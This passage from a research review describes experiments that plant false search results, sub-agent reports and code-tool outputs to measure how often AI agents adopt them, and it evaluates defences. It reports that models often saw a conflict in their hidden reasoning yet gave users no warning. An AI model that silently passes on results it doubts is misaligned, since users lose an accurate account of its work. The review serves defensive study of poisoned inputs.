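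### Reversing a mistaken penalty

If later evidence shows that the source was right, the agent should undo the penalty as well as correct its belief. In the chief executive example, Olsson's model lowered trust from 0.90 to 0.85. Once the agent knows that the report was true, it should count it as one right claim instead of 0.32 of one, which raises trust to 10/11, or 0.91.

Undoing a penalty under the asymmetric rule takes more work, because each later change depends on the score at the time. Suppose a mistaken flag halves a source's score from 0.90 to 0.45, and ten right claims then raise it to 0.67. Replaying the record with the flagged claim counted as right gives a score of 0.94. The agent can do this only if it kept a log of each claim, its verdict and the evidence for it, not just the current score.

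The agent should also recheck claims it rejected because of the lower score, and reduce its trust in whatever led it to blame the source. The evidence that clears the source needs to come from somewhere the source doesn't control, or a dishonest source could plant it.

Agents built on the same model will tend to flag the same true claims as false, which is a problem when agents share source reputations. A hundred such flags may reflect a single mistake, so agents should count them as roughly one observation until someone independently confirms that the source was wrong. An agent that discovers its complaint was wrong should withdraw it, and every agent that lowered the source's score because of that complaint should reverse the change.

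## Whether present agents doubt wrong tools and web pages enough

If agents pass on most falsehoods without noticing them, it hardly matters whether a caught error should lower a source's trust score by two points or by half. Several experiments from 2026 planted falsehoods in what agents read and measured how often the agents let them through. Most measured an agent's reaction to one falsehood, not how it revises its trust over time. The agent typically starts each question with an empty memory, reads a planted claim, answers, and never uses the same source again.

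### False search results, summaries and calculations

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with three tools and altered the part of each tool output that mattered for the answer.

- **Web search.** The agents answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as the former chancellor Olaf Scholz when the question asked for Germany's current chancellor.
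- **Sub-agent.** This is a second language model to which an agent hands part of its work. The agents summarised 45 papers and novels with the help of its reports, each of which got one main claim wrong.
- **Code tool.** The agents used a tool that runs Python programs to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The experimenters multiplied or divided every number the tool printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and in half of the problems they also reversed its sign.

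The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent carried the planted claim into its final answer. The override rate is the same share, counted only over items the model usually got right without the tool.

| Average of 14 models | Web search | Sub-agent | Code tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
| Adoption rate | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Override rate | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

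With the code tool, models varied widely around the average, from Muse Glimmer, which adopted the false answer 4.9 percent of the time, to GPT-5.4-nano, which adopted it 60.4 percent of the time. With web search, every model adopted it at least 41 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four larger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted the false answer about half the time overall, and on 33 to 40 percent of the questions they had answered correctly without searching.

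A high adoption rate doesn't prove bad judgement, because search is usually more reliable than a model's memory. Suppose memory is right 55 percent of the time, search is right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. These rates are close to the models' scores from memory and with accurate search results. When the two disagree, the odds that search rather than memory is right are (0.95 × 0.45) to (0.05 × 0.55), or about 16 to 1. Even on questions where memory is right 90 percent of the time, the odds are still about 2 to 1 for search. A second search wouldn't have helped the agents, because the experimenters had removed the right answer from the results.

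Agents sometimes adopted a wrong answer even when they had good reason to reject it. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without a tool, but several switched to the planted answer, Albert II, a monkey that flew on a rocket in 1949 and never reached orbit. In another version of the test, the planted answer came from an unrelated question, so the search results named "11" as the German chancellor, for example. Agents still adopted such answers in 12.6 percent of cases.

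An agent has even better reason to believe a code tool than a search engine, since Python almost never miscalculates, but the agent can also check the result. Agents were better at resisting errors that were easy to see. They adopted 56 percent of wrong results with the right sign but only 15 percent of those with the wrong sign, and 57 percent of wrong logarithms but only 13 percent of wrong additions.

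When six of the models received the same wrong numbers from the user instead of from the tool, adoption fell from 40.2 to 1.8 percent. The two conditions aren't quite comparable, because a model without the tool had to work out the answer itself. But the result suggests that the models could do most of the arithmetic and stopped relying on their own work when a tool was available. They could also have easily exposed the fault by asking the tool for 2 + 2, since the experimenters altered every number it printed.

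In more realistic tasks, the damage depended on whether the agent could check what it was told. Agents that relied on a sub-agent's report to answer multiple-choice questions about a long text they had never seen adopted the report's false claim 94.7 percent of the time. On arithmetic word problems, agents adopted false claims 21.5 percent of the time. When a task required both a fact and a calculation, and the tools supplying them were both wrong, accuracy fell from about 98 percent to between 20 and 26 percent.

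### Doubts that the user never sees

Some agents adopted a false result even when their reasoning referred to a conflict or included the correct value. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning that six models produced before their final answers. When Qwen3-235B-Think adopted a wrong calculation, its reasoning referred to a conflict 96 percent of the time and included the correct value 64 percent of the time, but only 7 percent of its final answers contained a warning to the user. For a smaller Qwen model, the reasoning included the correct value in 73 percent of such cases, and none of the final answers contained a warning. A few of the conflicts concerned rounding or formatting, but that can't explain how often the correct value appeared.

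Other models left less evidence of doubt. GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning mentioned a conflict in only 4 percent of its wrong calculations, but its provider releases summaries of the reasoning, which may omit such remarks. Across all 14 models, 4.2 percent of the answers that adopted a false search result or calculation included a warning. Muse Glimmer gave most of these warnings, and without it the figure was 1.5 percent.

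This kind of silence is worse for trust revision than an ordinary mistake, because a system that scores tools by the agent's final answers would count each of these cases as a success and raise the tool's score. An operator who wants a usable record therefore needs to log the conflict when it appears in the agent's reasoning, whatever the final answer is.

### When a tool is worse than no tool

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) added a third condition to the comparison between a wrong tool and a right one. In this condition, the tool returns nothing useful and the agent has to rely on its memory. Only the search results differed between conditions, while the agent's instructions, available actions and eight-step limit stayed the same. In the misleading condition, the results came from pages other than the ones the agent needed.

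The table gives F1 scores on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one page. F1 measures word overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accurate results | No results | Misleading results | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |

With misleading results, every model did worse than with none. The last column follows from the other three. If a search tool misleads the agent in a share q of its tasks and is accurate in the rest, the agent scores (1 − q) × accurate + q × misleading on average. It does better without the tool once q exceeds

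(accurate − none) ÷ (accurate − misleading)

Qwen2.5-7B should give up the tool once it misleads the model 56 percent of the time (22.5 ÷ 40.1). For GPT-4o the threshold is only 21 percent, because it can answer many of the questions from memory. Llama-3.1-8B has almost nothing to fall back on, so it should keep using even a tool that misleads it nine times out of ten.

All the models in this study date from 2024, and the Qwen and Llama models are small. Newer models know more, which should lower the break-even point, but they may give up on a bad tool sooner. The collapse may have come as much from continuing to search as from believing the results. GPT-4o took 7.81 steps on average with misleading results, so it usually kept searching until it reached the limit. An agent that revised its trust after three or four useless results could have stopped and answered from memory, which would have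 brought its score closer to 52.7 than to 2.8.

The models recovered well from a misleading first search if later searches were accurate. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 in that case, compared with 44.8 when every search was accurate. It scored only 9.5 when the tool kept returning wrong pages on a closely related topic.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a filter that ran each search twice and discarded the results if they didn't match. When 70 percent of results were misleading, the filter blocked every misleading one, yet it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by only 5.9 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 4.8. One reason is that it also discarded good evidence. Although 30 percent of single results were accurate, two independent results would both be accurate only 9 percent of the time, and the filter accepted 8 percent of pairs.

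The other reason is that rejecting a result helps only if the agent has something better to use. The filter raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate by 27 percentage points on the 73 questions the model could answer from memory, but made no clear difference on the other 227. Simply warning the models that tools might be unreliable added 1 to 6 points.

### One false page among many true ones

An agent on the web can usually consult other sources. To test whether agents do this, three studies added false pages to collections that also contained the evidence against those pages, or at least many other sources on the subject.

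For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four invented internets with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. The laws, companies and events in them are fictional, so a model couldn't answer from memory. Agents answered 587 questions, ten times each, with and without a false article at the top of the first search results. In one example, at least four articles gave the maximum fine under an invented law as $2.5 million. The false article gave it as $8.7 million, cited a nonexistent study, and called the true figure a common misunderstanding.

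*DRNoise* (2026) set a harder task, in which no page stated the right answer and the agent had to work it out from scattered records. For one question, the agent had to identify the supplier that had a valid safety certificate on a certain date and had delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records led to the answer. The experimenters then added one ordinary-looking trade review that named a different supplier.

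| Study | Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Ozgur | GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| | o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| *DRNoise* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |

Shah and Ozgur tested models from 2024 and 2025, but the scores of the newer models in DRNoise fell at least as far. Shah and Ozgur had instructed their agents to be sceptical and to compare sources, yet the agents' scores still fell. People who used the same search tool on 50 of the questions, with a similar warning, scored 98 percent without the false article and 93 percent with it. The sample is small, but it shows that the evidence was good enough to settle the questions.

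The third study, *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), used real research questions to test agents that run many searches and then write a long report. A system called MisKnow-Agent invented a false conclusion for each of 100 tasks and wrote documents to support it. One false conclusion was that a chemistry program had a new feature that solved the user's problem, backed by invented benchmark results and a favourable review in a leading journal. The experimenters added the documents to the search results of two open-source research systems, each running on three different models. A report failed only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it merely mentioned it.

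None of the reports endorsed the false conclusions when the documents were absent. With one document present, 54.7 percent did, and with five, 58.3 percent did, so extra documents added little. Google's Gemini Deep Research was more sensitive to repetition, and its rate rose from 27 percent with one document to 54 percent with three.

The models that ran the agents could recognise these documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with access to search, including the three that ran the agents, all judged it misleading. But those three often accepted a document's conclusion when their job was to write a report. Still, an invented product feature is hard to disprove during ordinary research, because no page documents its absence. The agent has to notice that no other source mentions the feature.

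### Why agents stop looking

The false page in *DRNoise* seems to have misled agents largely by making them stop searching early. GPT-5.4 made 7.1 searches on average without the false page and 4.5 with it. It found at least one true record every time, but the share of runs in which it found a complete set fell from 45 to 16 percent. When *DRNoise* gave it all the records at once, it answered 91 of 100 questions correctly despite the false page, so it could usually weigh the evidence once it had it. In two of the cases the study examined closely, though, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer after finding the records that refuted it.

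A simple model in the paper shows how much early stopping can matter. Suppose an agent needs m more searches to find a refutation and has a probability s of stopping before each one. Even if it always makes correct use of a refutation, it will give the false answer with probability

1 − (1 − s)^m

An agent with five searches to go and a 20 percent chance of stopping before each one has a 67 percent chance of stopping before it finishes them. Raising the agent's search limit doesn't help, because the agent stops before it reaches the limit.

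The studies differ on how false information affects how much agents search. Searching fell in DRNoise and barely changed in Shah and Ozgur's experiment. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, agents often made more tool calls when tools returned wrong results, especially with the code tool. A likely explanation is that a wrong calculation conflicts with something the model can work out for itself, while the agent has nothing to contradict a false page about an unknown supplier until it has assembled the records, so the page seems to complete the task.

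Timing had a large effect for a similar reason. Zhu and colleagues found that 40.5 percent of reports endorsed the false conclusion when the documents appeared in the first search, and 85.5 percent when they appeared in the last. For WebThinker, one of the two research systems, the rate rose from 28 to 88 percent. Its early figure was probably low because later research pushed the false documents aside, not because WebThinker recognised them as false. An agent would do well to search specifically for any important claim that turns up late before reporting it.

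The effect of search rank is less settled. Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents rely too heavily on the first result, but they tested the false article only in that position. When Zhu and colleagues put the false documents first in the list, 66.2 percent of reports endorsed the conclusion, compared with 64.5 percent when the documents came last. The false page in DRNoise was not guaranteed the top position, and it did just as much damage. An attacker therefore probably doesn't need the top position, but the page must still rank high enough for the agent to see it, since these agents received only the first five or ten results of each search.

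Agents did take some account of where a claim came from. Of the tasks GPT-5.4 had solved in DRNoise, it switched to the false answer on 84 percent when the false page was a trade review and on 54 percent when it was a hesitant post by an anonymous forum user. Presenting the page as an official audit made no further difference. Zhu and colleagues invented the publishers in their tests, including the prestigious institutions. They found that 61.0 percent of reports endorsed the conclusion when the publisher was prestigious and 46.2 percent when it was obscure. Gemini Deep Research endorsed far fewer of the obscure publishers' conclusions, at 8 percent. Format mattered more than prestige. Documents written like academic papers succeeded 61.0 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for social media posts.

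### What remedies achieve and what they cost

The easiest remedy is an extra instruction. Yang and colleagues tested three such instructions on six models. The first told the agent to compare tool returns with its own knowledge, the second to make another tool call when the two conflicted, and the third to tell the user about conflicts. The first number in each table cell is accuracy when the tool was right, and the second is the adoption rate when it was wrong.

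| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% / 75.4% | 68.1% / 39.0% | 99.8% / 40.2% |
| Compare with own knowledge | 90.9% / 67.6% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 100.0% / 31.2% |
| Check with another call | 94.2% / 70.0% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% |
| Report conflicts | 93.3% / 72.0% | 66.4% / 38.0% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

Telling agents to consult their own knowledge reduced adoption of false results most for search, but it also made them reject correct results. When search was right, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 90.7 to 71.5 percent. In a comparison on the same questions, the instruction lowered adoption of false results by 5.3 points and accuracy when search was right by 3.3 points. If adopting a false result and rejecting a correct one are equally harmful, and every avoided adoption becomes a right answer, the instruction helps overall only when more than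 3.3 ÷ (3.3 + 5.3), or 38 percent, of search results are false. Few search engines are wrong that often, so for most uses the instruction would take agents from doubting search too little to doubting it too much.

The instruction to make another call did much better by this measure. In the same comparison, it lowered adoption by 4.0 points and accuracy by 0.1, so its benefit outweighs the lost accuracy once about 2 percent of returns are false. The instruction is probably more useful than this result suggests, because a second search in the experiment could only return more false results, while a real one would often find the truth.

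More specific instructions can help much more. In *DRNoise*, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false page from 12 to 28 percent. An instruction to distinguish summaries from the underlying records and rely on the records raised it to 67 percent. The experimenters wrote that instruction knowing what kind of falsehood they had planted, which a developer usually won't know. The instruction is still sensible for any agent with access to original records.

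Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on one of their research systems: an instruction to treat retrieved claims as unverified, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. Without either defence, 60 to 76 percent of reports endorsed the false conclusion, depending on the model. With both, 15 to 62 percent did. For the weakest model, using both defences worked slightly worse than using either alone, possibly because the second agent searched the same contaminated collection and found the false documents again.

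Labeling search results had little effect. Yang and colleagues labeled the false results as low-reliability and told the agents to take the label into account, which reduced adoption from 75.4 to 70.3 percent. Without that instruction, none of the labels made a significant difference on average. However, all the results of a search carried the same label, so an agent that heeded the warning could not switch to a result marked as more reliable.

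Changing the models themselves was no more successful. Yang and colleagues trained three models by several methods:

- Training on examples of good answers lowered accuracy with correct search results in all three models, by between 1 and 11 points, and didn't reliably reduce adoption.
- Training on pairs of responses, in which one response resisted the falsehood and the other adopted it, reduced adoption in all three, but by less than 5 points.
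- Reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers whether or not the search results were true, mostly kept accuracy intact. Adoption fell in one model and rose slightly in the other two.

These methods used only a few hundred examples or questions each, so the results say little about what a large developer could achieve.

The last remedy works on a model's internal activity. Yang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell from this activity, almost without error, whether a calculation the model had accepted was right, but the model wasn't acting on that information. They then tried steering the model, which means adding a fixed pattern to its activity while it writes. They took the pattern from the difference between the model's responses to wrong and right tool results.

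A weak dose reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption of wrong calculations from 58 to 45 percent, and the model still got every problem right when the tool was right. At four times that dose, adoption fell to 3 percent, but accuracy with a correct tool fell from 100 to 10 percent. The weak dose did not work for Gemma-4-31B. It lowered adoption slightly, but accuracy when the tool was wrong fell from 17 to 7 percent, so the model had mostly replaced the tool's wrong answers with other wrong answers.

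### Falsehoods that chatbots reject

Ordinary chatbots did much better in a test by NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR, with questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread (Huo 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). Popular chatbots mostly debunked these stories and were better than search engines at not repeating them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

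This is consistent with the experiments. An adoption rate covers only the cases in which a falsehood has reached the agent, while the NPR test covered the whole product, including whatever keeps propaganda sites out of the search results. The falsehoods in the NPR test also came from governments that spread them widely. Such stories tend to attract fact-checkers, so a chatbot can find a refutation or may have learned one in training. Nobody had refuted the claims in the experiments, because the experimenters had just invented them.

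One result from *DRNoise* supports this explanation. When the experimenters replaced one of the two sets of records with a report that stated the right answer directly, GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false page present rose from 12 to 63 percent. Agents seem to resist a false claim much better when the truth is equally easy to find. Few people write a page to correct a small mistake about one member of Congress, which may be why the Husted error on the Ballot Brief reached Copilot's users.

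## Whether agents adjust correctly to a source's record

Some experiments from 2026 gave agents a record of their sources' past answers or told them how reliable a source was, which most of the tests with planted falsehoods did not do. To use this information well, an agent has to notice it, use it to estimate the source's reliability, and choose an action that suits the estimate. Models that manage one of these steps often fail at the next.

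### Records that models overlook

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether small models respond to an adviser's record at all. Each model had two advisers, one that had answered five earlier questions correctly and one that had got all five wrong. After training that rewarded correct final answers, the models scored 84 to 87 percent on new mathematics and programming questions, where they could read both advisers' reasoning.

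The experimenters next swapped the advisers' roles, so that the one with the perfect record gave the wrong answer. Accuracy would have fallen sharply if the models had been relying on the record, but it never changed by more than about 5 points. Ignoring the record might be sensible for a model that can judge the reasoning itself, but when both advisers were wrong, accuracy fell to between 20 and 49 percent, always below the same model's score after training to answer alone. The models were probably picking whichever argument looked better.

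The model did better when it first described each adviser from the history alone, then answered the new question using that description instead of the history. Even without training, this raised one small model's score on programming questions from 50 to 76 percent when it saw the advisers' answers but not their reasoning.

Larger models were already good at reading a record, and named the most reliable of four advisers more than 85 percent of the time. In a general-knowledge test of only 90 questions, three of the four advisers were deceptive. Gemini 3 Flash scored 84 percent when it saw only the advisers' current answers, and 98 percent when it first described each adviser from the record. Relying on the record also made the model easier to mislead. Its accuracy fell by more than 40 percent when the trusted adviser gave the wrong answer.

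### Paying to check a partner

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by how much agents spent on checking one another. Four agents play a series of escape-room games. To get out, they need a four-part password, and each agent knows the arithmetic puzzle behind only one part. An agent can see who has endorsed an answer to another puzzle, but not the answer itself. In each round it can do one of three things:

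- pass
- pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it
- volunteer a password

A correct password frees all surviving agents, who each score the number of coins they have left, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one randomly chosen agent dies.

Three of the agents run on the model under test. The fourth, D, follows a script that makes its answer right or wrong in each game. The other three have to infer D's errors from conflicting answers to D's puzzle or from the death of a volunteer. They carry a running summary from one game to the next.

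Some models check far more than others regardless of what their partners do. Chen therefore compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games, and counted fewer checks than that baseline as trust. The table gives the average number of checks per game, with the share aimed at D in brackets. If checks were split evenly among the four puzzles, that share would be 25 percent.

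| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 (7%) | 0.4 (14%) | 1.2 (48%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 (3%) | 0.6 (0%) | 2.8 (28%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 (24%) | 1.3 (12%) | 2.1 (25%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 (24%) | 2.2 (24%) | 2.2 (25%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 (14%) | 1.2 (6%) | 2.3 (20%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 (26%) | 5.7 (24%) | 5.2 (22%) |

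When D was always right, the first four models checked roughly 60 to 85 percent less than they did without memory. GPT-5.4-mini, which already checked little, had a smaller reduction, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly reduced its checks at all.

The drop covers all checks, and most of them were on agents other than D. Those agents all ran on the same model. The drop therefore measures trust in the whole team more than trust in D. Saving effort doesn't fully explain it, though, because most of the models checked more when D had failed once than when it had always been right.

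### Whom agents check after a failure

After D's single failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed far more of their checks at D. GPT-5.1 made fewer total checks than it did without memory, but it checked D nearly three times as often (about 0.6 times per game, up from 0.2). An operator who looked only at the total would conclude that GPT-5.1 trusted D.

Chen describes the two Claude models as rechecking the whole team instead. The figures support this for Opus, which made about 0.8 more checks per game than it did with a reliable D and split them almost evenly between D and the others. Sonnet made no extra checks after a single early failure. When D failed in both of the first two games, each Claude model directed more than half of its checks at D. So whether a model blames one partner or suspects everyone seems to depend on the strength of the evidence as well as on the model.

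Suspecting everyone can be reasonable at first, because a volunteer's death shows that some part of the password was wrong but not which part. Once a check has shown that D's answer was wrong, further checks of the others are mostly wasted.

Failures also reduced trust that had already formed. When D was right for three games and then failed twice, Opus's checks rose to 2.5 per game and Sonnet's to 2.9. Checking then declined as D gave right answers again, but most models hadn't returned to their lowest level by the eleventh and last game. Chen compares this slow recovery with people's tendency to give bad impressions more weight than good ones.

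The simple counting rule also predicts slow recovery, so slow recovery alone does not show that these models follow an asymmetric rule. After one failure and ten right answers, the Beta score is 11/13, or 0.85, which a partner with a clean record reaches after four or five games.

### Whether clustered failures deserve more suspicion

The timing of D's failures had a large effect on whom the Claude models checked. Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its checks at D when D failed in games 1 and 2, but only 24 percent when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53 and 37 percent. The total number of checks was almost the same in both cases.

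Chen argues that an agent that only counted evidence wouldn't behave this way, because there are just as many spread-out failures and one is more recent. But part of the gap may arise because the averages leave out the games in which D was wrong. With failures in games 1 and 5, three of the nine remaining games come before the second failure, when the agents had less reason to suspect D. Agents that had relaxed by game 5 may also have missed the second failure.

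A stronger reaction to clustered failures can also be sound reasoning if a partner's reliability can change, as in the earlier example of change-point detection. Suppose D is either in a good state, in which it is wrong 5 percent of the time, or in a bad one, in which it is wrong half the time. It has a 20 percent chance of starting in the bad state and a 10 percent chance of switching between games. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities that D is in the bad state:

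| Games D gets wrong | Just after the second failure | Going into game 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 95% | 22% |
| 1 and 5 | 81% | 34% |
| 4 and 5 | 95% | 41% |

Two failures in a row justify more suspicion at the time, but not later. By game 9, a partner that failed in the first two games has been right six times in a row and deserves the least suspicion of the three.

The calculation supports aiming a larger share of checks at D when its failures are more recent. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did this, but Opus did the opposite. In games 9 to 11, Opus aimed 55 percent of its checks at D if D had failed in games 1 and 2, and 39 percent if D had failed in games 4 and 5. The corresponding shares were 82 and 92 percent for GPT-5.1, and 21 and 43 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

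Chen suggests that agents remember past results as a compressed summary, and that two failures in a row are easier to summarize as a pattern than two scattered ones. An agent could easily keep copying "D is unreliable" from one summary to the next after the evidence for it was out of date. An agent that kept a dated list of D's results could see how old the failures were.

Psychologists have a similar debate about people, whose predictions of random sequences lean too heavily on the latest events. According to *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, a prominent explanation is that people wrongly assume the world keeps changing. The paper instead proposes that precise beliefs take mental effort, so people let old observations fade. *Human Inferences about Sequences* shows that a learner who allows for change will react to the exact order of recent events even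 when the sequence is random, so an effect of order does not prove faulty reasoning.

The kind of neural network behind language models can detect changes very well when trained to do so. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) reports that such networks matched the best possible methods after training on sequences that shift at an unknown point. A general-purpose model without that training has a harder task when it must detect a change in a partner from a summary of past games.

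The result on clustered failures is the least secure in the experiment. Chen ran each failure schedule only ten times per model, and the condition with a reliable D only five times. Over the whole run, Opus also directed 27 percent of its checks at D when the failures came in games 4 and 5, compared with 37 percent when they came in games 1 and 5, so clustering didn't always increase suspicion.

### Why constant checking was fatal

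Gemini 2.5 Flash scored worst under every schedule. Across the schedules with failures, it made 5.6 checks per game and survived 44 percent of the time, while GPT-5.1 made 1.9 checks and survived 84 percent of the time. Of Gemini 2.5 Flash's deaths, 99 percent happened because nobody had volunteered a password.

This follows from the rules, under which an agent needs three rounds to see all three of the other puzzles. If its teammates are equally cautious, nobody volunteers in those rounds and one agent dies in each. Its chance of surviving all three is 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2, or one in four. It would do better to volunteer immediately unless the password had more than a 75 percent chance of being wrong.

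This is excessive distrust in a setting where delay is deadly. If waiting had been harmless and a wrong password had killed the whole team, the most cautious model might have done best.

Scores also depended more on checking little than on judging well when to check. GPT-5.4-mini barely adjusted to D's record, but it seldom checked anyone and scored 3.4 coins with a reliable partner, about the same as Opus and more than Sonnet's 3.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 3.8 coins with a reliable partner to 1.9 when D failed in games 1 and 5, while Sonnet's fell only from 3.1 to 2.7. An operator who expects frequent failures might therefore choose a different model from one who expects few.

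### Sources declared to be wrong

Agents in the escape room had to work out D's reliability, whereas *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* stated the source's reliability in the prompt. Two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, answered four-option questions. They were told that a predictor was right with probability r and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random, and then were told the predictor's choice.

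The predictor picks a given option with probability r if that option is right, and with probability (1 − r) ÷ 3 if it is wrong. The hint should therefore multiply the odds of that option by

3r ÷ (1 − r)

At 25 percent accuracy, the correct multiplier equals 1, so the hint should change nothing. Below 25 percent, the hint should make the hinted option less likely. The table compares the correct multiplier with the average effect on each model's answers.

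| Stated accuracy | Correct multiplier | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| 95% | 57 | 54 | 6.8 |

If a predictor is never right, any option it suggests must be wrong. Yet Qwen chose the suggested option 79 percent of the time after a hint from such a predictor, compared with 49 percent without a hint. It responded almost perfectly to a predictor that was right 95 percent of the time, so its main weakness was not discounting bad sources enough. Gemma gave nearly the same weight to every predictor.

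Both models could use evidence against an option when the prompt stated it directly. When told that a professor thought an option was *not* the answer, the models chose it less often. But they failed to take the extra step of treating an always-wrong predictor's choice as evidence against that option.

A verbal description of the source worked better than a percentage. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" multiplied the odds of choosing the suggested option by only about 1.5, while a hint from the user's dog multiplied them by 11 for Qwen and 8 for Gemma. But even the malicious actor's hints made the models choose the suggested option more often on average. Reliability labels on search results also had little effect on larger agents.

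Training may be partly responsible. In the same study, a small artificial network that earned equal rewards for following an informative source and an uninformative one learned to follow both. The two language models are tiny by current standards, because the experimenters needed hundreds of answers to each question, which wasn't feasible with large models. The result may not hold for the models that run most agents.

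### Doubts that don't lead to questions

An agent can also judge a source correctly but fail to act on that judgement. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 build block structures from the instructions of two speakers, Pia and Lisa. Each speaker gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out a colour or a number. The natural guess is that the missing detail matches the last structure built. This guess was always right for Pia but right only 4 times in 12 for Lisa. The models saw the intended structure after each attempt.

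In the first experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. When instructions were incomplete, GPT-5.1's confidence was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's was 0.28 points lower and Claude's was 0.1 points lower. All three remained confident about Lisa's complete instructions, so they had correctly lowered their confidence only for the kind of instruction she got wrong.

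In the second experiment, the models could ask one question per instruction. A right structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question deducted 5. The answer was always truthful, so a model that asked and then built the structure correctly gained 5 points. A guess that is right with probability p earns 10p − 10(1 − p) points on average, which is more than 5 only if p is above 0.75. A well-adapted agent should therefore soon stop asking Pia and always ask Lisa. Under the Beta rule with a uniform prior, three right guesses in a row are enough to bring the score above 0.75.

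| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Right structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models adapted well. GPT-5.1 showed the clearest doubts about Lisa in its ratings, but it never asked her anything. Guessing at her incomplete instructions loses 3.3 points on average, which is about 8 points worse than asking. Gemini asked Pia almost as often as it asked Lisa, and nearly every question to Pia wasted 5 points.

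People did better, although the comparison is loose because asking took only the effort of typing and they got no reply. The 40 participants who asked any questions asked one on an average of 37 percent of trials with Lisa and 28 percent with Pia.

Bila and colleagues found two further faults. In the first experiment, Gemini's mistrust of Lisa carried over to Pia when Pia came second, and its trust in Pia never fully recovered. When asked to compare the speakers, all three models correctly judged Pia easier to follow, but they also judged that Lisa left out details more often, though both left out the same number. A model that remembers a source's record this way may learn to distrust short instructions, when the problem is that one speaker's omissions are misleading.

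### Decisions with a known best answer

In the games with D or Lisa, an agent may choose badly because it has misjudged its partner or its options. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* makes these two errors easier to tell apart. Its 324 scenarios state every relevant probability and price, so the experimenters could calculate the best action at each step. Each scenario requires three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or avoid it.

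In one scenario, an agent assigns a partner three jobs, of types X, Y and X. For each type, the partner has a 70 percent chance of being good at the work. It succeeds 90 percent of the time if it is good and 30 percent if it is bad. After the first job, a software update has a 40 percent chance of resetting the partner's ability at X, making it equally likely to be good or bad. A failure on the last job loses 12 units, while using a backup that always works loses 3.5 units.

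If the partner succeeds at the first job, the probability that it is good at X rises from 70 to 87.5 percent. The possible update lowers this to 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 72.5 percent, so the partner has a 73.5 percent chance of succeeding at the last job. The expected loss from relying on it is 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, so the agent should skip the backup. If the partner fails the first job, the expected loss rises to 5.88, and the agent should pay for the backup. The result of the Y job shouldn't affect the choice.

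| Model | Scenarios with all three decisions right |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% |

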